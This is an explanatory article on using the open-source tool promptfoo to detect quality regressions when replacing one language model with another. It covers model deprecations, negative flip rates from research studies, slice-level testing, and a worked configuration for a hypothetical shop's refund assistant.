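# Testing for quality regressions with promptfoo when switching AI models

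## Why applications have to change models, and what promptfoo is

Promptfoo is an open-source program for testing applications that rely on large language models. A developer writes a set of inputs and the checks that a good answer must pass. Promptfoo sends the inputs to one or more models and records which answers pass. Developers often use it to decide whether to replace one model with another. A new model can score higher on every public test and still do worse at an application's particular task, and a developer's own test cases can reveal this before customers encounter it.

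In an invented example, an online shop has a refund assistant that replies to customers' messages according to the shop's refund policy. The developers have 200 test cases for it and are considering replacing its current model with one of two candidate models, A or B.

### How an application calls a model

The shop's software reaches the model over the internet rather than running it on the shop's own computers. It sends a request to the model provider's API (application programming interface, the rules for how one program makes requests of another) and receives text in return. The request contains the name of a model, the developer's standing instructions and the customer's message. OpenAI's *Working with evals*, a guide for developers, gives a simple example of an application that sorts IT support tickets. The request names the model `gpt-6-astra`, the instructions tell it to answer with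 one word, either "Hardware", "Software" or "Other", and the ticket is a complaint about a monitor that won't turn on.

The instructions stay the same for every ticket, and only the complaint changes. So developers write a prompt template, a fixed text with gaps for the parts that vary. In OpenAI's guide, a gap is a variable name inside double curly braces, which the software fills in for each ticket. The shop's template might contain the refund policy and some rules about tone, with gaps for the customer's message and the order date.

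Switching models can be as simple as changing the model name in the request. But the prompt template stays the same, and the developers wrote and adjusted it based on the old model's answers. A sentence that reliably made the old model ask for an order number may not have that effect on the new one.

### Snapshots and aliases

The model name in a request may refer to a snapshot, which is a fixed version of a model that the provider says it will not change. It may also be an alias, which the provider can later point to a different snapshot. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` was a snapshot and `claude-sonnet-4-5` was an alias for the most recent snapshot of that version. An application that uses an alias can start getting answers from a different model without any change to its code.

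Some aliases move often. OpenAI's *Changelog* has four entries between early May and early August 2026 for new snapshots behind `chat-latest`, which follows the model ChatGPT is using. OpenAI recommends other models for applications in regular use. In a 2023 blog post, which a developer quotes in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, OpenAI said it lets customers stay on a particular version because, although most of its measurements improve with a new release, there may be "some tasks where the performance gets worse".

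A model's name does not always show whether it is a snapshot or an alias. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic has left the date out of its model names, but a name such as `claude-sonnet-4-6` is still a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls it a common misconception that such names lead to the newest version. According to the same guide, a snapshot's weights (the numbers that training produced) stay fixed, but Anthropic can change the systems around them, including the safety classifiers and the software that routes requests, and this occasionally causes small differences in behaviour. A developer on a fixed snapshot therefore still has some reason to rerun the tests from time to time.

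### Forced switches

A snapshot delays a change of model only until the provider retires the snapshot. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets a minimum notice period of six months for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, such as those for chat or coding. Notice for preview models can be as short as two weeks, and OpenAI advises against using them for critical work unless the customer can move to another model quickly. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice for publicly released models.

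According to the copy of Google's announcements in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google has instead automatically redirected requests for two of its older models since 1 December 2026. Requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro go to a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash go to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

| Model | Date of notice | Last date | Length of notice | What happens to requests afterwards |
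|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 days | They fail |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 29 days | A newer model answers them |
| GPT-5 (August 2025 snapshot) and o3 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months | They fail |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days | They fail |

Anthropic now lists Sonnet 4.5 as retired. Its snapshot lasted 14 months, and the GPT-5 snapshot will have lasted 16, so a team that builds on a model the week it comes out can expect to replace it in a little over a year, and a team that adopts it later has less time. Developers then have a two-month notice period to pick a candidate model, run their tests, repair the template and release the result, which is not long if they still have to write the tests.

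The best replacement can also change before developers switch. OpenAI gave notice on 11 June that it would retire GPT-5, then released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July and recommended it as the replacement. By late November, Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, November 30 to December 11* (2026), compiled from the providers' own notices, listed GPT-6.1 Sol instead. Developers who tested their application in July but put off the switch until December had a newer model to consider, which their July tests did not cover.

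On Anthropic's API, a call to a retired model returns a 404 ("not found") error, so the refund assistant would stop answering and the shop would notice. Google's automatic routing keeps many applications running, but a new model could then be writing a shop's refund decisions before the shop has tested it. Google did warn of API changes that can break existing code, so some developers will have noticed the switch. Retirement dates can also depend on where a company buys access. Amazon Bedrock, which resells Claude, sets its own schedule, and Anthropic tells customers of cloud platforms to look up their dates rather than wait for an email.

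### Voluntary switches

Developers also choose to change models, for example to save money. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, and charge more for output tokens than for input tokens. OpenAI's *Models* lists GPT-6 Astra, which it describes as OpenAI's most capable model, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol costs a fifth of that, and GPT-6 Luna a hundredth. Suppose the refund assistant handles 100,000 messages a month, with 1,500 input tokens and 300 output tokens for each. The monthly bill would be $3,000 with Astra, $600 with Sol and $30 with Luna. If Luna can handle refunds, a shop that uses Astra is wasting nearly all of the $3,000, but the shop can only find out by testing Luna on its own refund cases.

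Prices also change. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on 30 July 2026, and Google doubled the price of Gemini 4 Carbon on 1 December, when an introductory offer ended. A lower price per token does not always bring an equal saving. Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs a third less per token than Sonnet 4.5 did, but Digital Matters notes a warning on Anthropic's pricing page that the newer models split the same text into about 30% more tokens. That would reduce the saving for the same text to about 13%.

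Teams also change models for speed. Anthropic rates Claude Haiku 5.5 as the fastest of its current models and recommends it for high-volume tasks in which delay matters, such as sorting and routing messages. A team may also just want better answers. In that case it has no deadline and can keep its current model if none of the candidates is better.

### Evaluations, regression tests and promptfoo

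An evaluation, or eval, tests a model's outputs against criteria the developer has chosen. OpenAI calls writing evals essential for a reliable application, "especially when upgrading or trying new models". A regression test is a narrower kind of eval that checks whether a change has broken anything that used to work. The term comes from software development, where developers make a change and then rerun the tests that the old version passed. For the shop, the change is the move from its current model to A or B.

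Ian Webster started promptfoo as an open-source project. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) described it early on in a short September blog post, *promptfoo*, which pointed readers to the tool's own tutorial. The tutorial compared a version of Meta's Llama 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 "on your own inputs". The developer put the prompts and checks into plain configuration files. One check was `not-icontains: AI language model`, which fails any answer containing that phrase, regardless of capitalization. Models of the time often began refusals with those words, so the check caught many unhelpful answers. The files have become more elaborate since then, but a promptfoo suite is still a list of inputs and checks that a developer can read and edit.

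Webster founded a company around the tool in 2024 with Michael D'Angelo, and the company soon turned towards security. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, they recall finding that tests for security and safety problems were the biggest obstacle to releasing AI products, especially in large companies. They say that more than 350,000 developers had used promptfoo, with 130,000 active each month. The code is under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, including in commercial products.

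OpenAI announced on 9 March 2026 that it was buying Promptfoo, subject to the usual closing conditions (OpenAI, 2026, *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo*). The announcement is mostly about security and barely mentions comparing models before a switch. OpenAI planned to build promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents, so that those companies could look for weaknesses such as data leaks and hidden instructions that hijack an agent.

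### The closure of OpenAI Evals

OpenAI already had an evaluation product, Evals, which ran on its website and through its API. On 3 June 2026, it announced that existing evaluations would become read-only on 31 October and that the service would shut down on 30 November. *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026), published the day after the shutdown date, still described the shutdown as scheduled and did not report whether it had happened on time. However, in a note added to *Introducing AgentKit* (2025), OpenAI wrote that Evals would not be available from 30 November onward.

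OpenAI sent its users to promptfoo. *Moving from OpenAI Evals to Promptfoo* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that both tools use test data, prompts, models and scoring criteria. Evals stored these on OpenAI's platform, while promptfoo uses a file that developers can keep beside the application's code. They can run the tests on their own machines, or automatically whenever someone changes the code.

The guide has users rebuild each evaluation by hand. In the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, cboisen reported looking for a button that would export an evaluation as a working promptfoo file and finding only an export of results. Another participant explained that the results file is useful for comparing past runs but lacks the information needed to run the test again. OpenAI warns that scores may not match across the two systems and that developers should check any rebuilt grader, especially one that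 uses a model as judge, before relying on it for decisions about regressions. A team that moved its tests and changed its model in the same week would have trouble telling which change had shifted the score.

Gonzales raises the more basic danger that a test never ran. If nobody has updated a release process that called Evals, it may still report success, and the team will mistake the missing result for a pass.

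### Can one supplier own the tool that compares suppliers?

Developers use promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with those of Anthropic, Google and others, and OpenAI earns money when developers choose its models. Webster and D'Angelo addressed this possible conflict of interest on the day of the announcement, writing that promptfoo would remain open source and keep supporting "a diverse range of providers and models". OpenAI promised to keep building the open-source project but did not mention other companies' models in its announcement.

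OpenAI's Evals platform could also test rivals' models. For some of these models, according to OpenAI's *Evaluate external models*, customers did not need an account with the other company. OpenAI was therefore willing to host comparisons that it might lose, but it then closed the platform with just under six months' notice.

Outright bias in the results seems unlikely, at least for simple checks. Developers write these checks themselves, anyone can read promptfoo's code, and a check that a reply states the right refund amount gives the same result whoever owns the program. Neglect is easier to imagine. Support for a competitor's new model might arrive some weeks late, which would hurt a team with 60 days to leave a retiring model. The default settings might also come to favour OpenAI's models, for instance as judges of other models' answers, though developers can override a default if they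 know about it. The licence offers some further protection, because OpenAI cannot take back code already published under it, and other programmers could continue developing a copy if they were willing to do the work.

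## What counts as a regression when a model is replaced

A regression is something the application does acceptably with its current model but not with the candidate. A test case regresses when the current model passes it and the candidate fails it. A suite regresses when its pass rate falls by more than the developers will accept, and so does a slice, which is a group of test cases that share a feature, such as all those about late deliveries. A candidate can regress on some cases, and even on a slice, while the suite as a whole improves.

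### The refund assistant's results

The refund assistant's current model passes 180 of the 200 test cases, candidate A passes 184, and candidate B passes 170. The developers compare the results case by case. A negative flip is a case that the current model passes and the candidate fails, and a positive flip is the reverse.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Both models pass | 170 | 166 |
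| Negative flips | 10 | 14 |
| Positive flips | 14 | 4 |
| Both models fail | 6 | 16 |
| Candidate's total passes | 184 | 170 |

The change in the total is the number of positive flips minus the number of negative flips, which is +4 for A and −10 for B. On the whole suite, then, A is an improvement and B is a regression. But A still breaks ten cases that used to work, so ten of its 16 failures are new. Its total does not show this, since a model that repaired four cases and broke none would also score 184. B breaks only four more cases than A does, and it falls so far behind mainly because it repairs so few of the old failures.

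Real upgrades can resemble B. Toloka, a company that sells evaluations, reported in its July 2026 post *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* that two GPT-5.6 models beat GPT-5.5 on most public tests of AI agents, but that every GPT-5.6 configuration scored lower than the matching GPT-5.5 one on 711 private business workflows.

Researchers report negative flips as a rate, but they use different denominators. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines the negative flip rate as a share of all cases, which gives A a rate of 10 in 200, or 5%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the cases that the old model got right, which gives 10 in 180, or 5.6%. The two rates are close for the refund assistant because its current model passes most of the suite, but they differ much more when the old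 model passed few of the cases.

### Why one new failure does not prove a bug

In ordinary software testing, one newly failing test is enough to stop a release. Suppose a programmer edits a shop's tax calculation, and a test that passed before the edit now fails. The program gives the same answer every time, so the edit must have caused the failure, and the programmer can find and fix the faulty line.

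Little of this applies when a model is replaced. A model's answers can vary from run to run, so a flip may be due to chance. The shop can't fix a fault inside the candidate model. It can reword the prompt template, but a sentence that fixes one case may break another. Two equally good models also usually fail on different cases, so nearly any replacement causes some negative flips.

Yan and colleagues demonstrated this last point with image classifiers, which label what a picture shows. They compared two copies of the same network that differed only in their random starting values for training. Both copies labelled 78.3% of the test images correctly, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences were losses, the second copy would have mislabelled about one image in 20 that the first had labelled correctly, without improving overall accuracy. The researchers also compared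 older and newer network designs. Every pair had some negative flips, so the software rule would have blocked all of those updates, including the large improvements.

Language tasks show the same pattern. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021), Xie, Lai and colleagues retrained BERT, an early language model, changing only the random starting point. On the four tasks they highlighted, between 2% and 4% of cases flipped from right to wrong. When they moved to a larger BERT on one of those tasks, accuracy rose by 0.35 percentage points, but 2.8% of cases flipped from right to wrong. In *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022), which covers tasks such as working out a sentence's grammar, as many as three in ten of an updated model's errors were new.

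Developers do better to treat a negative flip as a reason to read the two answers side by side. The exception is a critical case, such as a test that the refund assistant never reveals another customer's address. As in ordinary software testing, failing that test is reason enough not to switch.

### Attempts to prevent flips

Yan and colleagues wanted to remove negative flips as well as count them. Their method trains the new network to imitate the old one's outputs, with extra weight on the images the old one labelled correctly, because plain imitation would also copy its mistakes. In one experiment, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4% and left the overall error rate almost unchanged. They named this training "positive-congruent" because the new model should agree with the old one where the old one was right.

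Xie and colleagues adapted the idea to language tasks, and Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues extended it to large language models in *MUSCLE* (2024). They trained a small add-on that moves the updated model's predictions towards the old model's wherever the updated model is wrong. This removed up to 40% of the negative flips in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) uses the same measure to check that a model learning to decline unanswerable questions does not also start declining questions it used to answer correctly.

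These methods require training the new model. The shop rents its model through an API, so it can count flips but cannot reduce them through training. Another approach is to predict which messages are likely to flip and send them to the old model while the provider still runs it. Sheng and Lu tested this idea on six updates of fairly small open models, using signals such as the new model's confidence in its answer and how far the two models' predictions differed. Some signals helped on some tasks, but none worked best everywhere. Many also require access to a model's internal calculations, which commercial APIs do not provide, so for now the shop has to run its cases to find out which ones flip.

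### How many cases flip in recent updates

Some model updates cause far more regressions than others. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) studied models that grade a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3. It counted a regression when the older model's grade exactly matched the human assessors' grade and the newer model's did not. It kept the prompts fixed and compared successive versions in six lines of models from four families. The table gives some of the results for UMBRELA, a prompt that asks for the grade directly.

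| Update | Exact grades before and after (2019 data) | Negative flips (2019 and 2020 data) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 45.0% → 46.7% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | 42.7% → 47.6% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 23.0% → 35.9% | 6.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | 58.1% → 42.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 55.8% → 35.6% | 28.0% |

Yu and colleagues describe the flips as shares of the judgements that the older model got right, but this is inconsistent with their accuracy figures. GPT-4o mini gave the exact grade for about 58% of passages over both years, and GPT-5 mini scored about 21 points lower. If the 28% flip rate were a share of that 58%, the score could have fallen by only about 16 points. The rates must therefore be shares of all judgements, which means GPT-5 mini misgraded nearly half of the passages that GPT-4o mini had graded correctly. Llama's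 flip rate was 6.7%, but Llama 3 had graded only about 23% of passages correctly, so Llama 3.1 got more than a quarter of those wrong.

The prompt made a large difference. EXAM, a more elaborate prompt, has the model rate how well the passage answers a fixed list of questions. With EXAM, negative flips between the two GPT models fell from 28.0% to 11.5%, but those between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash rose from 4.8% to 11.5%. Flip counts therefore depend on both the models and the prompt, so the shop cannot rely on counts from someone else's application. The study's scoring was also strict, since a grade of 2 counted as a failure when the human gave 3.

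*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) provides stronger evidence on commercial models. Xu and Wu put 900 public test questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a question as worse only if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was statistically significant. They compared each pair of models on specialist knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, making nine comparisons. In the six where the average score rose, between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions still became reliably worse. Xu and Wu had picked tests on which the models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, so a suite full of easy cases would probably show fewer losses. Even so, A's ten negative flips in 200 (5%) would not be unusual.

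### Why slices are often the right level

If a few per cent of cases break in almost every update, developers need a way to tell scattered losses from a pattern. In an early study of this problem, *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) argued for looking at slices, or subsets, of the test data. They treated each pair of five OpenAI GPT-3.5 models, released between March 2022 and September 2023, as a possible update, which gave ten updates. They tested four prompts for labelling text as toxic or non-toxic on 1,000 public comments and 174 GitHub discussions.

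Ma and colleagues found that accuracy fell in 59% of the combinations they tried. Across all the updates, 10.9% of individual labels went from right to wrong. Of the updates that raised accuracy, 88% still broke at least one label, which is less striking given that one comment in 1,000 is enough. They concluded that a suite that counted every such flip as a failed test would be unmanageable, and that overall accuracy was too coarse to show developers what to fix. They proposed that a regression test should cover a slice of the data and fail only when the slice's score changes by more than a set threshold.

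In their GitHub data, toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the set but 90% of the regressions. Most regressions were therefore cases where a newer model missed abuse that an older one had caught, which is a serious problem for a moderator but doesn't show up in the average. Attacks on somebody's code accounted for 33% of the regressions on toxic discussions, compared with 22% of all toxic discussions, though that finding rests on only 16 discussions.

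Newer models also get worse at particular subjects while improving overall. When Xu and Wu moved from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on their knowledge questions rose by 2.3 points, but the average on the 57 medical questions fell by 3.2. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) tested two pairs of small open models on 2,000 exam questions. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 overall but did worse in physics, while Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 but did worse in law. The Llama result would have given a team no reason to check law. The Qwen losses are less certain, because chance alone could have produced that many.

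For the refund assistant, suppose that 25 of the 200 cases concern damaged goods. The current model passes 23 of them and A passes 18, because A breaks six and repairs one. A still passes four more cases than the current model across the whole suite, but customers with damaged goods are clearly worse off. Six negative flips in one slice probably share a cause, such as a sentence about photographs in the template that A handles differently, so the developers may be able to fix them together. If the six flips were on unrelated topics, the developers would have much less evidence of a shared cause.

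### Losses on one aspect of an answer

A reply can also get better in one respect and worse in another. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares the Python code two models write. Both models attempt the same programming tasks ten times. The tool then runs each program to see whether it works, scans it for faults such as duplicated code, and measures its speed and memory use.

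The researchers used it on the move from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o. On 164 short algorithm problems, the share of correct programs rose by 4 percentage points, but the share that used something they had not defined or imported rose by 11 points. On 1,140 more realistic tasks, that fault rose by 52 points and the share of correct programs fell by 12. In the next comparison, GPT-4o mini wrote correct programs more often than GPT-4o did, but its programs were slower on 80% of the algorithm problems. The slowdown on each problem may have been small. The figures for correct programs and for missing definitions or imports are net changes, so they do not show how many individual tasks changed result in either direction.

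A check on correctness alone would have approved GPT-4o mini without showing that its code was slower. Similarly, a refund case that checks only the amount will pass a reply that leaves out the return address. Cases that both models fail can also hide a regression. Suppose the current model fails a case because it hands an easy question to staff, and A fails it because it invents a 60-day return period. The table counts this under "both models fail", but A's answer is much worse.

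### Changes that are not regressions

A candidate model will word nearly every reply differently from the current one. "Your $40 refund will arrive within five days" and "Expect your $40 back in five days or less" are equally good, and if a check accepts only the first, the developers should fix the check.

Formatting changes are harder to classify. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score on Xu and Wu's instruction-following test fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring but by only 0.04 points under loose scoring, which allows small departures in format. Almost the whole loss was in formatting, and whether that counts as a regression depends on who or what reads the output. A customer will overlook a stray asterisk next to the refund amount, but it is a regression for the shop if a payment program that requires a bare number rejects the output, as it may.

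A style requirement is also different from a personal preference. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a service that mainly helps call-centre staff answer customers' questions. The team measured correct answers, "I don't know" replies, output format and style separately. Before seeing the candidates, Verint had written down a requirement that answers avoid stock phrases such as "according to my sources". One candidate, Qwen3-32B, used such phrases in 7.5% of answers on an internal test with its reasoning mode on and 2.1% with it off, so the team dropped the reasoning version. A developer at the shop who finds A's replies a little stiff has only a preference. If it matters, the developer can turn it into a criterion and apply it to both models, and may find that the current model fails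 it too.

If the application uses an alias, quality may also have changed since the last test, before the developers try any candidate. Ma and colleagues compared the March and June 2023 snapshots behind the alias `gpt-3.5-turbo`. Accuracy on the public comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with their simplest prompt, but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with a prompt that included two worked examples. A team that compared a candidate with results it had saved in March would have wrongly attributed these changes to the candidate. Customers still notice such a loss in quality, but rejecting the candidate will not reverse it.

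### When the net score is enough

A developer might reasonably object that this attention to flips is misplaced, because a wrong answer is just as bad for the customer whether or not the old model would have got it right. On this view, 184 passes are better than 180, whichever cases they are.

As the objection shows, a team that looks only at negative flips will tend to keep whichever model it already has. If the shop had started with A and were considering a switch to the model it actually uses now, it would count 14 negative flips and ten positive ones. In Yu and colleagues' study, moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 broke 6.7% of judgements, but moving back would have broken 21.8%.

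The net score is enough when every failure does about the same harm and nobody depends on particular answers. For example, a program might sort thousands of product reviews into positive and negative so that a manager can follow the monthly average. One misread review does as much harm as another, and nobody acts on a single label.

Refunds do not meet the first condition. Suppose each of A's 14 positive flips saves a staff reply that costs $3, or $42 in total. A single negative flip in which A grants a $60 refund against the shop's policy would wipe out that saving. Casey and colleagues likewise preferred an "I don't know" to a confident wrong answer. A net score could account for this by weighting each case by its cost. This works in principle, but the shop would have to put a price on every kind of failure, and it would probably need to read the flips to do so.

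The second condition matters when people work alongside the model. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) paid online workers to spot defective objects in a game, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents and accepting bad advice cost 16. Workers could also ignore the advice and work out the answer themselves for no reward, so they did well only if they learned when the AI was likely to be wrong. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. Workers did better after the update if the AI made no new kinds of error. If it did, they did worse than workers whose AI had not improved, because they had to relearn when to trust it. Their results later levelled off, so part of the harm came from having to adjust.

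This argument is weak for most of the shop's customers, who write once or twice and never learn the assistant's habits. It is stronger for the shop's staff. If they have learned that they can approve the assistant's answers about late deliveries at a glance, even two or three negative flips on that topic could reach customers before anyone noticed.

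## How a promptfoo suite runs and scores

A promptfoo suite is a text file, normally called `promptfooconfig.yaml`, and the command `promptfoo eval` runs it.

### The configuration file

Suppose the shop now uses GPT-6 Sol, and candidate A is the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna. The file below compares them on two of the 200 test cases. The other 198 would follow the same pattern.

```yaml
description: Refund assistant, current model and candidate A

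prompts:
  - |
    You answer refund requests for an online shop.
    Policy: full refund within 30 days of the order date.
    If goods arrive damaged, ask for a photograph.
    Today's date: {{today}}
    Order date: {{order_date}}
    Customer's message: {{message}}

providers:
  - id: openai:gpt-6-sol
    label: current
  - id: openai:gpt-6-luna
    label: candidate-A

defaultTest:
  vars:
    today: 1 December 2026
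  options:
    provider: anthropic:messages:claude-opus-5-5
  assert:
    - type: latency
      threshold: 5000
      metric: speed
      weight: 0

tests:
  - description: Cracked kettle, within 30 days
    metadata:
      topic: damaged-goods
    vars:
      order_date: 20 November 2026
      message: 'My $40 kettle arrived cracked. Can I have a refund?'
    assert:
      - type: contains
        value: '$40'
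        metric: amount
        weight: 2
      - type: llm-rubric
        value: Asks the customer for a photograph of the damage
        metric: instructions
  - description: Unused lamp, after 30 days
    metadata:
      topic: late-request
    vars:
      order_date: 3 September 2026
      message: 'I never used this $60 lamp. Please refund me.'
    assert:
      - type: llm-rubric
        value: Declines the refund and explains the 30-day limit
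        metric: policy
```

`prompts` contains the prompt template, and `vars` (variables) contains the values for its placeholders. `providers` lists the models under test. Each `id` gives the company and the model, and the developers choose the `label`.

Settings under `defaultTest` apply to every test case. The file sets today's date to a fixed value there because the correct answer depends on the date. If the template used the real date, the kettle order would exceed the 30-day limit in late December, and a model that correctly refused the refund would fail the case.

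Each entry under `assert` is an assertion, promptfoo's word for a single check. The `contains` assertion checks whether the reply contains "$40". The `llm-rubric` assertion sends the reply and the written criterion to a model judge, and `latency` measures the response time in milliseconds.

The `provider` line under `options` sets the judge. Without it, according to Promptfoo, the program picks a judge based on which companies' credentials it finds on the machine, so two colleagues with different credentials could get different grades for the same reply.

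Another default is to include a model's reasoning in the output, according to Promptfoo's *Configuration*. Developers can turn this off, which for Claude means setting `showThinking` to false. Otherwise, a `contains` check could find "$40" in the reasoning even though the reply to the customer never mentions an amount. If only one of the two models exposes its reasoning, that model has an unfair advantage.

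Larger teams often prefer to keep test cases in a spreadsheet, with a row for each case, a column for each variable and an `__expected` column for the check. Dave Guarino used a Google Sheet to test how well models answer questions about SNAP, the US food assistance programme. *Exploring Promptfoo via Dave Guarino's SNAP evals* (Willison, 2025) describes running this suite. One case asks whether somebody with a drug felony conviction can get food stamps in Kentucky, and passes if the answer contains "YES". Another describes a letter refusing benefits, and a model judge checks that the answer mentions an appeal or a hearing. A benefits specialist could correct either row without learning YAML, promptfoo's configuration format.

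### The grid of prompts, models and test cases

Promptfoo combines every prompt with every model and every test case, unless the developer restricts the combinations. For the refund assistant, one template, two models and 200 cases produce 400 replies. Adding candidate B would bring the total to 600, and adding a second version of the template would double that to 1,200. By default, the program runs each combination once and sends up to four requests at a time, according to Promptfoo's *Reference*.

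The full grid is not always the right comparison. If the developers reword the template to suit candidate A, they mainly want to compare the current model on the old template with A on the new one. Promptfoo's *GPT vs Claude vs Gemini* shows how to assign particular prompts to particular models. This compares two versions of the application, so the developers can't attribute a difference to the model alone.

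A variable can also hold a list, and promptfoo then tests every combination of values. One case with three messages and two order dates produces six results for each model. This saves typing, but the case then counts six times in the pass rate, so a suite that relies on lists may accidentally give some topics too much weight.

The `metadata` lines in the example let the developers run the cases for one topic at a time. Adding `--filter-metadata topic=damaged-goods` to the command selects only the cases with that topic, so developers fixing a sentence about photographs don't have to pay for the other 175 cases on every attempt.

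### Reading the results

The command `promptfoo view` opens the results in a web browser. Each row is a test case, and each column is a prompt and model pair, so the two replies in the cracked kettle test case appear next to each other. Promptfoo's *Using the web viewer* lists filters for failures, errors and differences between columns. Selecting a reply shows the prompt that produced it and the outcome of each assertion.

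A chart plots the scores of two columns against each other and colours each point by which column scored higher, which quickly shows where candidate A did worse. However, a lower score is not always a negative flip, because candidate A's reply can lose part of its score and still pass, or both models can fail the test.

Reviewers can also overrule a grade by marking a reply as a pass or a fail, and promptfoo includes these ratings in its exports. If they correct the current model's grades but not the candidate's, the comparison is unfair.

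Willison found that promptfoo stores past runs in a database on the developer's machine. It can export them in several formats, including HTML for a manager who wants to read the replies, CSV for spreadsheets and JSON for further processing. Each JSON result has fields for success, score and any error, so a short script can match the two models' results for each case and list the negative flips.

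### Using a saved run as the baseline

A saved run can serve as the baseline for a later one. For example, the developers might save the current model's results in November and test a candidate in January. The viewer's Compare action shows how two runs differ, with additions in green and removals in red. Promptfoo's *Output Formats* suggests putting the date in each exported file's name so that the team can tell a baseline from later runs.

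The comparison is fair only if the test cases, template, judge and settings stay the same. The promptfoo version can also matter. Many commands in its documentation begin with `npx promptfoo@latest`, which fetches the newest release each time, so a change in how promptfoo grades replies could look like a change in the model. Recording the version and reusing it prevents this confusion. Running both models side by side on the same day avoids most of these problems.

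The shop should export all 200 replies before the provider retires the current model, because it will need a saved baseline after that. Promptfoo's *Command line* describes an option, `--model-outputs`, that accepts a file of existing replies in place of new ones. The developers can use it to apply a check they think of in January to replies from a model that no longer runs.

Another option, `--filter-failing`, reruns only the cases that failed in an earlier run. The developers can use it to check whether a new sentence in the template has fixed those cases. They still need a full run before they switch, because the sentence may have broken some of the 180 cases that passed.

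### How promptfoo calculates a score

Each assertion gives a reply a score, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Each assertion also has a weight, which is 1 unless the developer changes it. The score for the test case is the weighted average:

score = (weight₁ × score₁ + weight₂ × score₂ + …) ÷ (weight₁ + weight₂ + …)

Promptfoo's *Assertions & metrics* illustrates weighted scoring with two assertions. The first, with a weight of 2, requires the reply to be exactly "Hello world". The second, with a weight of 1, requires only that the reply contain "world". If the model answers "Goodbye world", it fails the first and passes the second, so its score is (2 × 0 + 1 × 1) ÷ 3, or 0.33.

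A check can also award part of a point. One example in the *GPT vs Claude vs Gemini* guide gives full marks to replies of up to 100 characters and none to replies of more than 1,000. The score falls linearly in between, so a reply of 550 characters would score 0.5.

By default, a reply must pass every assertion whose weight is above zero to pass the case, whatever its score, so "Goodbye world" fails. Doubling the weight of the refund-amount assertion lowers the score of a reply that gets the amount wrong but does not change the pass rate.

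### How a threshold can hide an important failure

Developers can replace this strict rule by setting a `threshold` for the test case. Promptfoo then compares the combined score with the threshold, so a reply can pass even if it fails individual assertions. In the "Goodbye world" example, the reply fails at a threshold of 0.5 but passes at 0.2.

Suppose the kettle case has four assertions. The assertion on the refund amount has a weight of 2, and those on a request for a photograph, the return address and a polite tone each have a weight of 1. The developers set a threshold of 0.5 so that a good reply won't fail over one small omission. Candidate A writes a polite reply that asks for a photograph and gives the address, but offers $20 instead of $40. It scores 3 out of 5, or 0.6, and passes.

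Giving the amount check a weight of 4 would lower the score to 3 out of 7, or 0.43, and the case would fail. But adding more checks later could undo this. If the reply passed a fourth minor check, the score would rise to 4 out of 8 and the case would pass again.

A safer approach is to group the minor checks in what promptfoo calls an assertion set, which can have its own threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, a reply must pass at least two of the three minor checks. The check on the amount stays outside the set, and the test case itself has no threshold, so a wrong amount always fails the case. Developers who need more complicated rules can write their own scoring function, such as one that fails a reply whenever a critical measure is too low.

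Thresholds also change the meaning of the pass rate. The viewer guide's definition, the percentage of tests in which all assertions passed, is accurate only for suites without thresholds.

### Named metrics and checks with no weight

The `metric` labels in the example group related checks across the suite. Promptfoo adds up the assertions labelled `amount` and shows a percentage for each model at the top of its column, with separate percentages for `instructions` and `policy`. The developers can then see whether a candidate states refund amounts more reliably but does not ask for photographs. They can also define a formula that promptfoo uses to combine several metrics after the run.

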